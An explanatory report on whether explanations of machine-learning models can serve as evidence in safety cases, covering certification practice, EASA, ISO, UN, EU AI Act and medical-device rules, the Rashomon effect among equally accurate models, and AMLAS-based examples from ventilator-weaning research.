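# Can explanations of AI models serve as safety evidence? Explainable AI, equally good models and certification

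## What does it mean to use an explanation as safety evidence?

Explainable AI is the study of how to show people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Much of its appeal is in products where a wrong output can kill, such as self-driving cars, aircraft systems and medical devices. Their developers have to convince others, often a regulator, that the product is safe, and researchers often propose an explanation of the model inside it as part of the proof. Whether an explanation can help prove this depends on what the proof has to establish, and engineers had worked out a good deal about that before machine learning.

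### Certification and the safety case

Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a system meets the safety requirements set for it. The authority did not build the system and cannot try it in every situation, so the developer has to give it reasons to believe the system is safe. In many industries the developer presents these reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

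Safety cases came out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 (*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control now require them, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, and a safety-case approach is central to it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

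A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. For a car's road-sign detector, the example that Paterson and colleagues work through, the top claim might be that the detector is safe enough for this car on these roads. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones (the detector finds stop signs in rain, it places them in the right lane) until a test result or an analysis can settle each one. The case also states its assumptions and the intended setting, because a claim that holds on a dry motorway may fail in a snowbound village. It must also separate dangerous errors from harmless ones, which an overall accuracy figure does not do. A detector that misses a stop sign can send the car into a junction at speed, and one that reads an exit-lane sign as applying to the main carriageway can make the car stop dead in fast traffic.

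*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, ASEMS, describes the evidence a safety case should contain. The evidence may be factual, historical, analytical, judgmental or the product of tests. At a minimum, it must show that the system meets its safety requirements (or that something adequate makes up for a failure to meet them), that the requirements are the right ones, and that each derived requirement can be traced to and from its source. This does not rule out using an explanation of a model as analytical evidence, but the explanation would have to support a particular claim, as all evidence in a safety case must.

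The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks that developers built the system to its specification, from validation, which checks that they built the right system for its purpose. A car that starts braking two seconds before a predicted impact, as specified, passes verification but fails validation if two seconds is too late on ice.

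### How engineers assure ordinary software

Much of the verification of conventional software relies on written requirements. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the process set out in the aviation software standard DO-178C. Engineers start from high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They split the function into components and refine the requirements into low-level ones, precise enough that a programmer can write the code without further information. Then they link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. This link, called a trace, can be as simple as a comment above a function giving the requirement's number.

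Engineers can find errors by tracing code to requirements and requirements to code. If they cannot trace a piece of code to any requirement, it may be superfluous or do something nobody wanted. If a requirement leads to no code, somebody probably forgot to implement it. Aravantinos and Diehl regard tracing as a pragmatic substitute for a full argument that each piece of code is justified, because it at least makes people think about the justification.

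The chain also lets a reviewer read the rule itself. If a line of code applies the brakes whenever an object ahead comes within a set distance, the reviewer can see that the rule covers objects no tester ever placed on the track. The reviewer may still doubt the sensor that measures the distance.

### What training removes

Developers train a model rather than write its rule themselves. They collect examples, such as street photographs with a box drawn round each pedestrian, choose the general structure of a neural network, and run a procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the labels. The result is a large set of numbers, and a reviewer cannot tell what rule the model follows by reading them.

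Aravantinos and Diehl argue that the low-level requirements are missing because engineers use neural networks for tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, that they have tried and failed to break into steps precise enough to code. They propose replacing these requirements with the training data, the network's structure and the training settings, since the training software needs these to generate the network. An assessor could then trace a photograph to the requirement "urban driving", which would justify including it in the data set but wouldn't show what the network learned from it. Without low-level requirements there are also no low-level tests, and nobody can expect a pass rate of 100 percent in the tests that remain.

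A learned component also has a different kind of specification. The National Academies observe that the data specify what counts as correct, and that this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible combination of inputs. Paterson and colleagues count more than six million values in a single high-definition video frame. The safety case therefore assumes that the model behaves smoothly, so that an input between its training examples produces a response between the ones those examples call for. The National Academies add that this is inherently difficult to ensure for some learning methods.

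The US Federal Aviation Administration acknowledges in its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* that existing software assurance practices do not consider the data-driven part of machine learning. Engineers who try to adapt these practices run into trouble early. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), on a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, counts writing traceable requirements among the most significant challenges. However, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that developers have fitted some learned components, including a classifier for runway signs, into conventional aviation assurance up to level C, the middle of a scale on which A marks software whose failure could be catastrophic. Above that level, they write, the standard methods are insufficient.

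Their own subject is an instructive exception. ACAS X, a new generation of airborne collision-avoidance systems, starts from an enormous table that gives the best advice to the pilot for each combination of positions, headings and so on. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than current aircraft computers can hold, so researchers train a neural network to reproduce it in compressed form. Christensen and colleagues do this for two simplified, open-source versions of the system. They run the network on every entry, find that their best designs get at least 97 percent right, and store the remaining entries in a small table that overrides the network. The combination then gives the correct output at every point of the grid. (Between grid points this particular check gives no guarantee.)

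Explaining why the network turns the aircraft left would add very little here, because a computer has compared the network's answers with a complete list of right ones. No such list exists for pedestrians, so explanations can be useful there.

### What explanations are, and who uses them

A trained model can give the right answer for bad reasons. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Such a system could score very well on test photographs that also tended to show bears in snow, but it would fail on a bear in a car park. Testing can catch this fault if someone thinks to include a photograph like that. An explanation that showed the system was relying on snow would reveal the fault even if nobody had thought of that test. The National Academies therefore list interpretability, along with estimates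 of a model's uncertainty and monitoring during operation, among the techniques that would have to become more important where requirements tracing falls short.

Explanations come in several families:

- Feature attribution gives each input a score for its share in the output. SHAP, a widely used group of such methods, borrows its way of dividing the credit from game theory.
- A saliency map does the same for images, marking the pixels with the most influence on the result.
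- A counterfactual describes a similar case with a different output, for instance what would have to change in a patient's condition before the model predicted a safe discharge.
- A causal model sets out which quantities influence which others, so that a person can work out what a deliberate change to one of them would do.
- A reasoning trace is text in which a model states reasons for its answer or action as it produces it. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the traces that link code to requirements.
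- An inherently interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough that a person can read its decision rule directly.

Attributions, saliency maps and counterfactuals are usually post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has been trained. Because they are produced separately, they can misdescribe the model. A short decision tree avoids this problem because the tree itself is the explanation.

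Different people need different things from an explanation. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) list many interested parties, from patients to insurers and the courts, but for safety evidence, three uses of explanations should be distinguished.

A developer uses explanations to find faults. The explanations don't have to be very reliable for this, since a misleading hint wastes an afternoon and a good one leads to a repair that the developer can test. For example, once someone suspects that a model relies on snow to recognize bears, photographs of bears without snow will show whether it does.

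An operator uses an explanation to decide whether to act on one output. For example, a doctor who reads that a model based its advice on a patient's breathing can compare that with the patient's condition and with test results the model never received. The explanation is one input to the doctor's decision, but a driverless car may have nobody to make such a decision.

An assessor needs an explanation to help prove, before the product goes into service, that the model is right for the right reasons. A safety case involves this third use, which is the most demanding because the assessor's decision covers very many future outputs that no person will review.

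McDermid and colleagues give a medical example of what an assessor might gain from explanations. They trained two neural networks on intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. One was right 86.5 percent of the time and the other 87.1 percent, so accuracy gave little reason to choose between them. DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method, showed marked differences. The first network gave close to zero importance to age, gender and ethnicity, and relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode. The second gave age and gender more importance. McDermid and colleagues conclude that performance alone is not enough to judge whether a model is suitable, and that explanations could form a key part of a safety case.

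They warn that the first network is not necessarily the less biased one, since removing a characteristic such as gender from a model's calculation rarely removes the risk of bias. They say the comparison lets regulators "ask the right questions". That is useful, but it falls short of evidence that the answers are good. They also point out that these methods describe what a model does and cannot justify it, so the justification has to come from the people who chose the data and the design.

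### From one explanation to the next pedestrian

Suppose a developer shows an assessor a thousand recorded scenes in which the car braked, and in every one the attribution method gives its highest score to a pedestrian. The assessor already knows from the recordings that the car braked in those scenes. The explanations belong in the safety case only if they support the inference from "the model used the pedestrian" to "it will brake for pedestrians it has not encountered", such as people wearing different clothes, walking under different street lights or pushing a bicycle.

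Attribution scores can fail to support a safety claim in three ways. The scores may be unfaithful, meaning that they misrepresent what the model computes, even if they look sensible. They may be faithful, but the region marked "pedestrian" may matter because of something that usually appears with pedestrians, such as the stripes of a crossing, as snow appeared with the bears. And even a model that responded to the person in all thousand scenes may respond to something else at night. A reviewer of conventional code can check these points against the written rule, but an assessor with attribution scores for a thousand scenes has to infer any general rule from those cases.

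Many researchers think the inference is worth making. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) calls explainable AI "essential for validating and trusting models" in applications such as autonomous driving, but also raises a difficulty that does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful.

The difficulty takes its name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same violent incident. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) borrowed the title to describe how many models fitted to the same data can perform about equally well but work differently. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random numbers it started from, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data, each giving a different picture. Breiman was criticizing statisticians who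 drew conclusions about how nature works from a single well-fitting equation. Rudin (2025) restates his point in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, saying that they could not determine which model had generated the data. An assessor faces a related problem. If the developer had trained the car's model again from a different random start, the result might have been just as accurate on every available test, but with an explanation that pointed to the crossing and not to the person on it. Spieker and colleagues found significant disagreement of this general kind among equally good models of real driving scenes. The assessor therefore has to consider whether the reassuring explanation in the file reflects something any good model would have to learn from the data, or chance in one training run.

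## What do standards and regulators ask explanations to show?

Regulators have written at length about explanations for users, such as pilots and doctors, but have asked much less of explanations for assessors, even though assessors need more from an explanation than users do.

### EASA's concept paper

The most detailed demands come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment. *Concept Paper Issue 02*, published in March 2024, sets out what EASA expects to ask of developers whose machine learning assists people or works in a team with them. The paper is not law, and EASA does not promise approval to developers who follow it. It can still matter a good deal because EASA may bring the paper's objectives into individual certification projects.

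EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system. It defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Reliability matters most to an assessor, because an explanation can be understandable and relevant but still false.

The concept paper divides explainability by audience. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want to see in detail how the model works internally. Operational explainability is for the end user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller.

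EASA's list of what the expert audience needs includes support for certification and a way to establish causal relationships between a model's inputs and outputs. The second is ambitious, because to show that a pedestrian caused a car to brake, a developer would have to show that the car would not have braked without the pedestrian. A high attribution score alone does not show that.

The objectives themselves are less demanding. Under EXP-01 and EXP-02, the applicant lists the people other than end users who need explanations and works out what each of them needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect leftover bias, and help show that there is no unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the applicant identifies and documents methods that meet those needs. For image networks, EASA gives examples such as saliency maps and pictures that most strongly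 activate a part of the network, but it calls them illustrative and expects research to produce better techniques. It sets no test of whether a method describes the network's computation correctly.

These examples come from a joint project with the Swiss company Daedalean. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) looks for gaps in "learning assurance" that explanation techniques might fill. Learning assurance is EASA's extension of conventional software assurance to trained models. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model meets its requirements on new inputs. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA puts particular weight on quantifiable limits on the drop in performance on new data, verification against a formal specification,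 and stable behaviour throughout the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is designed to work).

EASA expects explanation methods to support this work, but it makes learning assurance a prerequisite for confidence in the model and says that explainability is "impractical" without that confidence. A developer who offers an explanation as the main reason to trust a model reverses EASA's order, which puts other grounds for trust first.

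Six more objectives, EXP-04 to EXP-09, fall under explainability, although most people would call them monitoring. The system should give a confidence level for its outputs. It should check whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain and whether its outputs stay within the expected performance. Somebody must be able to retrieve enough recorded data to reconstruct an accident, and an airborne system should store that data in memory that survives a crash. These objectives are fairly concrete, and an assessor could test most of them without knowing why the network produced a particular output.

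EXP-10 to EXP-17 cover explanations for the end user, which should be clear, help the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate, and suit the user's expertise and workload. For example, if a system can lower the landing gear by itself, the crew should know beforehand, because the gear affects the aircraft's performance. But EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation. It also observes that explanations are one of several factors in how trustworthy a system seems to its user, though a system could seem trustworthy without being so.

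In the last of these objectives, EXP-17, EASA asks the applicant to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation". Of the operational objectives, it is the closest in meaning to the word "reliable" in the definition. EASA gives several pages of suggestions on detail and timing, but under EXP-17 it gives none on how to demonstrate validity.

How much explanation the user needs also depends on the level of automation. When the AI only improves what a person perceives, EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit design sufficient. When the AI advises or acts alongside a person, that person needs explanations. When the AI operates entirely by itself, there is no end user who needs an explanation. EASA expects to need development explainability at every level, so the case for a fully autonomous aircraft would have to rely on the objectives for experts, which don't specify how accurate an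 explanation must be.

EASA will initially refuse machine-learning components that contain items at assurance levels A or B, the two most demanding levels for aircraft systems, and it applies corresponding limits in air traffic management. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D. EASA set these limits because operational experience is limited and it does not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives. It makes no exception for a model with unusually good explanations. For components within these limits, EASA accepts that developers may not always manage to open the "black box" and has a separate set of measures for the risk that remains, so approval doesn't strictly depend on a full explanation of the model.

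### Aviation rules in 2026

Binding European rules for AI in aviation are still being developed. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) dates the agency's first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, to 10 November 2025. EASA's page for the proposal describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

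The proposal keeps some of the concept paper's caution. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it would at first limit the criticality of AI systems and bar safety-related ones from learning while in service. It described operational explainability as a way for operators to understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decision-making. Read literally, that would exclude many neural networks that EASA is prepared to consider at lower levels of criticality.

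In June 2026, EASA (2026) released *Proposed Issue 03* of the concept paper for ten weeks of comment. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation that may have no person present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on its opening chapters, the draft keeps the two kinds of explainability. The essay also reports that where engineers cannot trace an output to a written rule, EASA proposes that they show the output occurred within the declared operating conditions. EASA would also allow a reduction of one assurance level for a system shown to make operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. Neither proposal replaces the written rule with an explanation of the model's reasoning.

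In the September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests questions that aviation authorities could put to applicants. The questions on AI assurance cover how developers selected the data and how they verified the model's performance, robustness and ability to handle new inputs. Explanations appear in the questions on the human role, together with alerts, override and training.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has no comparable set of explainability objectives. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for the agency's own work. It calls for an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses, and it distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn. The FAA also intends to rely on industry standards. The most important is a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation that the American body SAE and its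 European counterpart EUROCAE are writing, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. As of June 2026, it was still in development with a target of December, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). Until an authority recognises that standard, applicants in the United States and Europe have to agree much of their evidence project by project.

### Road vehicles

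The car industry's older functional safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a bug in the code. A pedestrian detector with no such fault can still be dangerous, because it may miss a person in an unusual coat. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting the system's use, and searches for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. The developer then has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. An explanation can help with the search by raising a suspicion for engineers to test, as with the bears on snow. The argument would then use the results of those tests and of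 any repair as evidence, and would not need the explanation.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. The specification covers the whole life of an AI system, from safety requirements and training data to monitoring on the road, and calls for an assurance argument, which is in effect the AI part of the safety case. It lists explainability, robustness and the ability to generalise among the properties that a developer may need to consider. A developer could therefore use an explanation to support a claim, but not as a substitute for testing. AMLAS, a published method for building safety cases for machine learning, also allows explanations as support for claims.

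ISO/IEC 22989, ISO's general vocabulary for AI, defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors behind a system's results in a way that people can understand. A note adds that this answers the question "why?" without trying to argue that the course of action was necessarily optimal. A system that brakes for a shadow and correctly reports the shadow as the reason is therefore explainable under this definition.

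Both vehicle documents are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. The UN regulation on driverless systems that countries adopted in June 2026 has more force. Countries that apply it will use it to approve vehicle types, and a parallel global technical regulation serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. New UN regulations generally enter into force about six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so this one would take effect in early 2027.

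Under the UN rules, the manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk. Assessors audit both and review results from test tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report safety problems. The vehicle must also record data that helps investigators establish what happened in a crash. These requirements concern the vehicle's behaviour and the manufacturer's management of risk. A manufacturer may include an explanation of its perception network in the safety case, but approval doesn't require one.

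### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems in areas listed in an annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Others are safety components of regulated products, or the products themselves.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it, such as hospitals) to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Thephrase "where applicable" leaves room for systems that cannot explain individual outputs.

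Article 14 deals with human oversight, where an explanation helps a person judge a system's output but does not replace that judgment. The people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available, and to disregard the output or stop the system. They must also remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice.

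Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers correctness. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions. The article does not mention explanations, so a provider cannot meet it by showing that explanations of the model's outputs are sensible.

The technical documentation required by Article 11 gives assessors something closer to an explanation of the model. Under Annex IV, the provider must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and their rationale, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters. A provider can meet much of this requirement by describing the design and training procedure, without knowing what rule the network learned.

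Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when they are significantly affected by a decision that a deployer bases on certain stand-alone high-risk AI systems. They can ask what role the system played in the decision-making procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. A bank might satisfy this by telling a rejected borrower how it used a credit score and which considerations were decisive. The article expressly excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, including road traffic management, and does not cover AI in products such as cars.

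Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which remain under their existing safety laws. EU legislators amended those laws so that when the European Commission adopts new technical rules under them for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 to 15. Article 108 makes this change for aviation and is why EASA has started its current rulemaking. Car manufacturers and avionics companies will therefore encounter these articles as adapted in vehicle approval or EASA's rules. By contrast, under the Act as adopted in 2024, medical devices that need review by an independent body count as high-risk systems and fall directly under all three articles.

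The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its high-risk requirements were originally to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone systems and from August 2027 to products, but the EU has postponed them. The Council gave final approval to the amendments in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Some other new rules apply from 2 December 2026, according to THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), but developers of high-risk systems do not yet have to comply with Articles 13 to 15.

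### Medical devices

In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators define transparency as the clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They use "logic" to mean how the device reached a result, and "explainability" to mean how well a person can understand that logic. The information is for clinicians, patients, administrators and others who need it to use a device safely or make decisions about care.

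These principles are not binding. Under them, a device can be transparent even when its logic is unavailable, as long as people know what it is for, how well it performs and where it tends to fail. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's January 2025 principles for good machine-learning practice similarly call for clear, essential information for users and for tests under clinically relevant conditions. To market a device in the US, a manufacturer must still show that it is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and explaining the model's reasoning is not a substitute.

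US law gives one kind of explanation a direct legal effect. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them. A developer who explains the advice well enough may thus avoid FDA review. The legislators relied on the clinician to check whether the explained advice was right.

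### How the regimes compare

| Text | Force in December 2026 | What it asks of explanations | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance, which EASA can bring into a project | Documented methods for experts; clear, timely and valid explanations for users | Engineers, authorities, investigators and end users |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | No fixed role; can help find hazardous scenarios | Developers |
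| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Explainability as one property among several | Developers and assessors |
| UN driverless regulation | Adopted, not yet in force | No fixed role in the safety case | Authorities |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, with duties from 2027 and 2028 | Output that people can interpret | Deployers and human overseers |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Law, for certain stand-alone systems | The AI's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements | Affected individuals |
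| 2024 medical transparency principles | Non-binding | The device's logic, when available | Clinicians, patients and others |
| US Cures Act | Law in force | A basis for advice that a clinician can review | Clinicians |

None of these regimes accepts an explanation as sufficient proof that a model reasons correctly. EASA comes closest to asking for such proof, since it wants explanations to help show that a model has no unintended behaviour and lists certification authorities among those who need them. But it lets the applicant choose the method and relies on learning assurance for confidence in the model's performance. The binding texts mostly concern explanations that help people use a system or contest a decision. A developer can comply with them and still have little evidence to show an assessor that, for example, a car will brake for the next pedestrian it encounters.

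The regimes offer even less guidance on equally good models. In the development process that Cima and colleagues describe, developers set a strategy for choosing between candidates, search for the best-performing one, and then evaluate a single trained model on test data. Cima and colleagues warn about evaluating several models on the same test data, but their concern is statistical, since careless comparisons can invalidate the guarantees about performance on new data. Article 15 of the AI Act requires a single system to perform consistently over its lifetime, but does not address what a second training run would have produced.

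EASA's Issue 02 comes closest to addressing the Rashomon effect. Its objective LM-11 calls for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability, and the guidance mentions random initialisation (the random numbers from which training starts) as a possible source of instability. However, Breiman's networks differed only in those numbers and had about the same test error, so a stability analysis that compared only error rates would have found little difference between them.

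## How could explanations fit into a safety case, and which kinds fit?

Regulators let developers include an explanation of a model in a safety case but give little guidance on where it belongs. Most of the detailed proposals come from researchers at the University of York, who are more hopeful about explanations than the certification experts interviewed in 2024.

### The case for including explanations

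The best argument for explanations is that they might expose faults that testing misses. Developers often take their training and test data from the same source, so both can contain the same misleading pattern, as with the bears in snow. Testing the model on more photographs from that source won't reveal that it relies on the pattern.

Explanations can also let experts use knowledge that nobody has managed to write down as a rule. Doctors have no agreed formula for when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator, but they know that sedation matters and ethnicity should not. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) argues that explanations let doctors apply such knowledge directly to the model, which partly makes up for the missing requirements. The paper favours feature attribution over extracted rules because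 doctors agree more easily on which factors matter than on how to combine them.

On this view, an explanation only has to change how confident a reasonable assessor should be that the model is safe. An explanation that shows that the model relies on snow should reduce that confidence. It is harder to say how much a sensible-looking explanation should increase it, because a faulty model can have one too.

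### Where explanations could enter the argument

AMLAS, the York method for building safety cases for machine learning, gives developers a structure into which explanations could fit. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
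2. Turn those into requirements that engineers can measure on a model.
3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train candidate models and choose one.
5. Verify the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen.
6. Install it in the system and test the two together.

For example, a car may have to locate pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. At the second stage, this could become a requirement that the box the model draws round a pedestrian is at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Each stage also supplies an argument template for the developer to fill in with claims and evidence. Paterson and colleagues report applications of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

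Explanations have a small part in AMLAS, which always requires a model to meet performance and robustness requirements but calls interpretability a "soft constraint". A developer who makes interpretability a safety requirement has to link it clearly to a safety outcome. At the fifth stage, every requirement needs at least one verification activity, normally testing or mathematical proof. Developers may add other kinds of evidence if they justify them, and an attribution result could enter the safety case this way.

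Developers using AMLAS also expect to have several acceptable models to choose from. In one example, five image classifiers all exceed the minimum accuracy for each of ten classes, and each is best at a different class. Hawkins and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between accuracies, and the best trade-off might differ between rural and urban areas. In this example, they do not consider whether the classifiers rely on different image features.

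Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give explanations a more prominent place in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Their catalogue of components for AI safety cases includes causal or explanatory arguments and "mechanistic" evidence. But they write that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks are not interpretable in causal terms, so developers may find these components hard to use.

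Jia and colleagues describe in more detail which methods belong in which phase of a model's life. They take four development phases from AMLAS and add a fifth for the model's time in service.

| Phase | Methods | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Prototypes, which are typical examples that summarise a data set | Understand large or unbalanced data |
| Algorithm selection | Comparison with inherently interpretable models | Weigh performance against explainability |
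| Model learning | Influential training examples; inputs altered slightly to fool the model | Find harmful data and make the model more robust |
| Verification and validation | Feature attribution across the data set; counterfactuals | Check for sensible factors and for robustness |
| Operation | Attribution and counterfactuals for one patient | Help a clinician decide |

They see no role for explanations in showing that the software is built correctly and gives repeatable results, since established software engineering methods can show this.

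Their worked example is a neural network for the same ventilator task that McDermid and colleagues used. In algorithm selection, the network scored 0.923 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.827, and a decision tree scored 0.808. They chose the network for its performance, so they needed post-hoc explanations.

Their use of explanations during model learning is probably the most convincing. Some patients in the records had needed the breathing tube put back within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too early. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without them was right. To explain the other network's mistake, the team used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a particular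 prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients who had needed the tube put back, and the team decided to leave such patients out of the training data. One test patient is weak evidence for that decision, but developers can check it by comparing the two networks on many more patients.

### An attribution result as evidence

In the validation phase, Jia and colleagues put an attribution result into the safety argument itself. In simplified form, that part of their argument runs as follows:

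- Claim: the network's predictions have a valid clinical basis.
- Argument: a suitable attribution method gives high scores to factors that clinicians consider relevant.
- Evidence: DeepLIFT scores averaged over the data set, a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators, and the opinions of clinicians.

The claim helps support the larger claim that the network meets its safety requirement of predicting readiness in good time. The evidence looks encouraging. The five highest scores were for the patient's level of sedation, the proportion of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero.

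An assessor who accepts this argument must also accept several unstated assumptions, including that the scores are faithful. DeepLIFT compares each patient with a reference chosen by the user, and the team used the lowest value of each input in the data. A real patient is unlikely to have all those values at once, and a different reference could produce a different ranking.

The average must also reasonably represent individual patients. Gender could have little influence over the whole data set and still determine the prediction for a small group. A relevant factor must also affect the prediction in the right direction. The assessor cannot tell from a high position in the ranking whether the network counts deep sedation for or against going ahead.

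A more problematic assumption concerns the ventilator's mode, which clinicians control. They may change it because they already think the patient is nearly ready. The network could then predict well by detecting their decision, but it would be much less useful for a patient whose readiness they had missed. The attribution score would look equally sensible in both cases.

The argument also depends on future patients resembling those in the records. If the assessor takes the ranking as a sign of what any good model would learn from those records, the argument depends on another training run producing a similar ranking too.

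Engineers could test many of these assumptions, for instance by varying the recorded sedation level while holding the other inputs fixed, or by measuring accuracy separately for patients whose ventilator mode had not recently changed. This would strengthen the safety case, but most of the evidence would then come from the tests rather than the explanation.

The team's evidence for robustness comes from three counterfactuals for one patient, the smallest of which changed five of the 25 inputs. They take this as a sign that the model is robust for that patient, while noting that one patient is not enough. But a counterfactual only shows that a change of a certain size can reverse the prediction, and the search might have missed a smaller one. A distant counterfactual is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, although a very close one would be good evidence that it is fragile. To rule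 out smaller changes, developers would need a proof or an exhaustive search.

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot assure safety by themselves. They expect that clinical trials will often be necessary, and they do not claim that their evidence justifies using the network on patients.

### Arguing that an explanation is good enough

A developer can make some of the hidden assumptions explicit by treating the quality of the explanation as a separate claim. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument for this. Its top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. To support that claim, the developer argues that the explanation uses the right method, reaches the right audience at the right time and in the right setting, and has a format the audience can understand.

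The claim about method is that the explanation is of the type needed, such as an account of a single decision after an accident, and is faithful enough to the model. Faithfulness needs its own evidence because, as Ward and Habli stress, an explanation can satisfy its audience without accurately describing how the system works.

However, a developer could complete this whole argument for an unsafe model. For example, a faithful explanation might clearly show engineers that a classifier relies on snow. The classifier would then be interpretable but still wrong. The wider safety case has to connect interpretability to something that makes harm less likely, as AMLAS requires.

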